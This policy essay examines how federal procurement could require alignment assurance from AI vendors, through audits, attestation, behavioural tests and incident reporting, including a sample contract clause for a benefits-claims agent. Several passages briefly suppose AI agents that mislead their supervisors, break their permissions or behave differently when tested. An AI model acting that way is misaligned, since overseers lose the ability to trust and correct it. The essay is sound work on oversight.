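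The Daily Signal's *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* proposes that OMB require AI companies to take part in ongoing safety testing and reporting if they want government contracts. Ongoing tests would suit products that change often better than a single review before release, though requiring companies to take part is weaker than requiring them to pass.

### Audits with four levels of assurance

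*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It calls for outside experts with deep access to confidential information to verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. Some co-authors work for organizations that would benefit from more demand for audits because they test or certify AI systems.

Auditors would examine misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. Unintended behavior includes harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal, so the audits would cover alignment. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

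| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company; mostly assess a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
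| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If an agency demanded an audit today, a determined company could therefore still deceive the auditor. The audit would be useful anyway, because it is harder to mislead an auditor who can read test records and interview staff than to leave a bad result out of a published document.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits in procurement, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defense. They also want agencies to require explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a model, whereas an auditor may depend on the developer for its fees. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, also favor insurance but note that insurers struggle to assess opaque models and that, because many products share an underlying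 model, one fault could lead to claims in several industries at once.

To avoid the problems of vendor-paid laboratories, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the nonprofit board that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

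### Recommendations from cybersecurity procurement

Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, drew lessons for AI from the Defense Department's cybersecurity rules and from FedRAMP. Schoemaker, an Air Force major, was a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper recommends that the government:

- sort AI systems into risk categories and set requirements for each
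- audit suppliers' compliance only in the categories where the risk justifies the cost
- train purchasing staff in the standards before enforcing them
- use outside auditors, overseen by a central government office, but leave the final approval to the government
- require suppliers to report AI incidents, and share the reports among agencies

Schoemaker argues against relying on self-assessment, citing among other evidence a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers. Seventy percent claimed to comply with the cybersecurity rules, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements, so at least four fifths of the claims were wrong. Schoemaker bases the case for training on the Defense Department's experience. Suppliers had to comply by 2017, but the department did not formalize training for its own staff until 2020.

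Schoemaker disagrees with Brundage and colleagues about what an auditor should examine. Schoemaker thinks outside audits could work for AI because the auditor would examine a single product, as in FedRAMP, rather than a company's overall practices. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, since a model can cause harm inside the developer's own offices before anyone buys it. They have the better argument on alignment, because a developer's training and oversight methods affect all its models and are hard to judge from one finished product. Company-wide audits cost more, but only a few companies build frontier models, whereas CMMC's shortage of assessors came from a queue of about 80,000 contractors.

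### How a voluntary framework becomes compulsory

Trump's June order states that it authorizes no licensing of AI models. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that purchasing can make the framework compulsory anyway, by three routes:

- Congress can write a purchasing standard into law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. It did not regulate private sales, but vendors found one accessible product cheaper than two versions, and other large buyers began to ask for the same documents.
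- A president can issue an order that OMB and the agencies then turn into contract terms, as happened with the two principles for language models.
- A single agency can favor participating companies when it compares bids, and a main contractor can demand participation from its suppliers. Neither needs a new rule.

Tillipman distinguishes a floor, which every bidder must meet, from a discriminator, which improves a bidder's rating. A discriminator often has more influence at first because companies respond to it before anyone announces a mandate. Suppose two developers offer similar models at similar prices, and only one has taken part in the government's tests. A purchasing officer who cannot evaluate either model has an easy reason to choose the developer that took part, and its rival will probably volunteer for the tests next time.

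Tillipman also argues that such frameworks tend to become requirements and outlast the administrations that create them. FedRAMP has done so, but a new administration ended software attestation after less than 20 months. The Pentagon suspended the rollout of CMMC's outside inspections about three weeks after the article appeared. A preference in bidding would be even easier to drop, because an agency could leave it out of the next solicitation.

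Tillipman objects mainly to the current framework's secrecy. A company could gain or lose sales because of a threshold it cannot see or challenge. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay confidential, but proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish the method, accredited firms run the tests, and the NSA supply classified details separately. CAISI had already completed more than 40 model assessments, though officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing about them. The case for a public method is even stronger for alignment, because a standard for whether an agent follows instructions need not contain military secrets.

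### The White House Accord

A newer voluntary framework comes closer to alignment assurance. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out for frontier models:

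1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It set no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to several. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to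 hold a board committee meeting on compliance, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". But the minimum standards are internal, and the auditor may start work before they exist. If a company sets itself low standards, an auditor can truthfully report that it meets them. Common Criteria vendors had similar freedom when they wrote their own security targets.

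The published commitments do not require a company to show the auditor's report to customers. An agency could ask for the report in a solicitation and give credit to bidders that provide it. This would cost the signatories little, since they will already have paid for the audit. Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell AI to the government, have not signed and might have to commission their own audits.

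### Auditors without accreditation

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and announce a favorable report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) similarly argues for rules and says a credible market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

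Both arguments come from people with a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Formal rules tend to favor firms that are already accredited, and small research groups that understand model behavior well might find them hard to meet. The complaint is still credible, because Common Criteria laboratories with high standards also reported losing business, and Brundage and colleagues want accreditation too. Desai acknowledges that professional auditors know about controls and evidence, that technical evaluators know more about how models behave, and that neither group is qualified to assess everything.

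One product Desai praises combines SOC 2, the private security audit that FedRAMP now accepts for entry, with quarterly tests of AI agents. If a developer updated its model monthly, those tests would cover only one of every three versions.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). A developer that must commission an audit for Illinois could send a federal agency a copy with little extra effort, though the auditor might not have examined what the agency needs to know.

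### What vendors write when a buyer asks

Until audits are common, agencies will depend mostly on what vendors write about themselves. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes OMB's current memorandum on buying language models for letting vendors evaluate their own products.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such disclosure works for state and local governments. It focuses on the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about an AI product's design, data, testing and oversight. The coalition behind the form has more than 600 public-sector members. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and spent months observing the coalition's work. Two researchers with expertise in AI governance and evaluation also reviewed 39 completed forms.

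Vendors' answers on the form often lacked the detail about design, testing and governance that an agency would need to make a decision. Agencies wanted the form to help them assess risk, while vendors often treated it as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. Legal risk, competitors and uncertainty about how readers would interpret an answer discouraged vendors from writing more. Vendors generally had to submit the form to join the coalition or sell to its members, but the coalition mainly checked that it was complete, so vendors had little reason to answer well.

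Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation, which agencies should follow with tests or an outside evaluation. The vendor employees they interviewed all worked for organizations of 200 people or fewer that sold products such as survey analysis and services for residents. Frontier developers have more staff to run tests and write about them, so their documents may be better. But they also face competitors and lawsuits, and many agencies will buy AI from small companies that build on a frontier model.

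### A clause for a benefits agent

Suppose a federal agency wants to buy an AI agent to process benefit claims. A clause demanding alignment assurance might read, in plain words:

> Before award, the contractor will show why the agency should expect this model, including in untested situations, to follow its instructions, stay within its permissions, refuse openly if it refuses, and never mislead the staff who supervise it. The contractor will state which version of the model each piece of evidence covers, and will renew the evidence when it changes the model.

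The table compares four kinds of evidence the agency could use.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who could check it | How soon an update makes it stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral test | How often the model broke the rules on a set of realistic claims | The agency, if it can run the test itself | Immediately, until someone repeats the test |
| Developer attestation | That the company ran the tests it describes and knows of no serious failure that it has left out | Investigators with access to company records, often after a whistleblower comes forward | Immediately for a statement about one version; a statement about working practices can last longer |
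| Outside audit | Whether company records support its claims and its oversight of training works | The agency can question the auditor; an accrediting body could review the auditor's work | Within days or weeks for findings about the model; more slowly for findings about management |
| Incident-reporting duty | Failures that someone noticed in real use | The agency, for its own claims; hardly anyone, for other customers' incidents | The duty continues, but old reports may not describe the new version |

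The behavioral test is the only one of these the agency can fully control. Its staff could invent claims that tempt the agent to misbehave, for example by setting an impossible deadline or leaving a restricted file accessible. But models may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use.

An agency can easily repeat the test after an update, but the result may be hard to interpret. Suppose the old version broke the rules on 6 of 3,000 test claims and the new one on 12. The update may have doubled the failure rate, but even if it had no effect, chance would give the new version at least 12 of the 18 failures about one time in eight. The agency would need a much larger test to be confident which explanation was right.

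The clause also covers untested situations, for which no test score is enough. The contractor would have to argue that the model's training should carry over to those situations. An agency could look for gaps in this argument, but it has no agreed standard for grading it.

No honest executive could sign a statement that a model is aligned, but one could sign a statement that the company knows of no test in which this version misled its supervisors, apart from those in an attached list. If company records showed otherwise, the government might have a case under the False Claims Act. A short list isn't necessarily a good sign, however. Suppose one developer ran 50,000 tests and found 12 failures, while another ran 500 similar tests and found none. At 95 percent confidence, the first developer's failure rate is below about 1 in 2,500, but the second's could be as high as 1 in 167. An agency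 that rejected any bidder with a recorded failure would reject the developer with the stronger evidence and give developers a reason to test less.

An outside auditor can find out whether a developer ran a test, disliked the result and left it out, which the agency cannot learn from its own tests. The auditor can also check whether the developer trained the model on the test questions.

Incident reports cover real claims, but the contractor may not see what happens to them. Federal contracts restrict what vendors can do with government data, and some agencies run models on systems that the developer can't access. The agency therefore has to look for failures itself. If the agent wrongly closes 1 claim in 1,000 and staff recheck 2,000 at random, they will find about two errors on average, but they have a 14 percent chance of finding none. Reports from other customers would help. Schoemaker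 notes that many products share the same pretrained models, so a failure in one may be a warning about the rest.

Because an update makes most of this evidence outdated, the clause needs a rule about timing. GSA's current clause requires notice of certain harmful changes within seven days. By then, the new version may have processed thousands of claims. The agency could instead require the contractor to keep the old version available for 30 days while staff repeat the tests, with an exception for urgent security fixes. That would add cost for a developer that normally moves all its customers to a new version at once.

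The agency would also have to choose between setting a minimum standard for the evidence and using the evidence to compare bidders. If the agency knows how often its own staff make comparable errors, that rate might be the most defensible pass mark. Otherwise, it could start by giving better ratings to bidders with better evidence, and set a minimum after it has seen what several developers can supply.

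### The warning from FedRAMP and attestation

*GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a comment on GSA's draft AI clause by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, raises the main practical objection. It warns against repeating mistakes that the government has already had to correct. FedRAMP encouraged separate federal products and then had to move away from them, and OMB narrowed, delayed and finally rescinded software attestation. The foundation expected GSA's draft to have similar effects, with fewer suppliers, slower updates and higher prices.

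FedRAMP is a strong precedent because a slow alignment review could also leave agencies using old models while private customers had newer, possibly better-aligned ones. Attestation is a weaker precedent because the government never published evidence of what attestation cost vendors or achieved.

The foundation was commenting on a general contract clause and did not rule out evidence of alignment. It asked for a minimal set of terms in every contract, such as data protection and incident reporting, with requirements for particular uses added to individual orders. The agency buying a benefits agent could then demand alignment assurance, while an office buying a tool to summarize public documents would not. Schoemaker's risk categories lead to much the same result. Dean Ball, who is on the foundation's staff, also co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*, although the paper states that co-authors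 do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Tailoring requirements to each order can duplicate testing. If 20 agencies write 20 different alignment clauses, a vendor may have to run 20 sets of tests. A common test method would limit this duplication, and each agency could still decide when to use it.

### The cost to small vendors

Nobody has established a price for an alignment audit. The closest comparison in these proposals is from cybersecurity. Schoemaker cites official estimates of about $14,300 a year for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. A supplier with the 25 percent profit margin of the invented company in the first section would need $57,200 of federal sales to cover the self-assessment and $148,000 to cover certification. Audits of frontier models would probably cost far more, because they involve scarce experts and confidential training records.

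A small vendor also lacks much of the evidence. A company with 30 employees that builds the benefits agent on another company's model can test the finished product but cannot explain how the developer trained the model. A sensible clause would let the vendor submit the developer's audit and test only what the vendor added, such as its instructions and the tools the agent can use. This arrangement works only if the developer agrees to share the audit, so agencies may need to ask the developer for it directly.

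Brundage and colleagues reduce the burden by aiming their audits at frontier developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Desai also wants expectations to match the risk, and warns that an assessment too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market.

### The federal share of AI revenue

A developer might ignore a demanding federal customer if it earns nearly all its money elsewhere. Recent figures for the government's share of AI revenue are scarce, partly because agencies often buy AI inside other software. Schoemaker puts federal AI awards in 2022 at $3.3 billion, about 0.4 percent of all federal contract spending that year, but the figure is old and does not show how much AI companies earned from other customers.

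Figures from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon give a rough idea of how much one developer depends on federal sales. Its Pentagon agreement averaged at most $100 million a year. That was probably no more than a few percent of its revenue, since the company expected to lose several billion dollars in 2026 from the government's measures. Defense contractors and related customers apparently buy far more, but an ordinary contract clause would reach only part of those purchases, because it covers a contractor's federal work and not its other business.

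Even a small federal share of a developer's sales can be enough to make it comply if the requirement has a fixed cost. A hypothetical developer with $20 billion of annual private sales, $200 million of annual federal sales and a profit margin of 25 percent would earn $50 million a year from its federal sales. It would pay $10 million a year for an audit and keep $40 million. But if the government required the audit to be finished before the developer released a model to anyone, and the delay cost 1 percent of private profit, the developer would lose another $50 million a year. Complying would then leave it $10 million a year worse off than giving up its federal sales.

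ARI's plan to screen models before public release carries this risk because a delay affects every customer. Developers would more readily accept a rule that let them release a model whenever they like but not sell it to an agency until the evidence is ready. Under that rule, federal buyers would wait longer for new models, and the review would not protect the public in the meantime.
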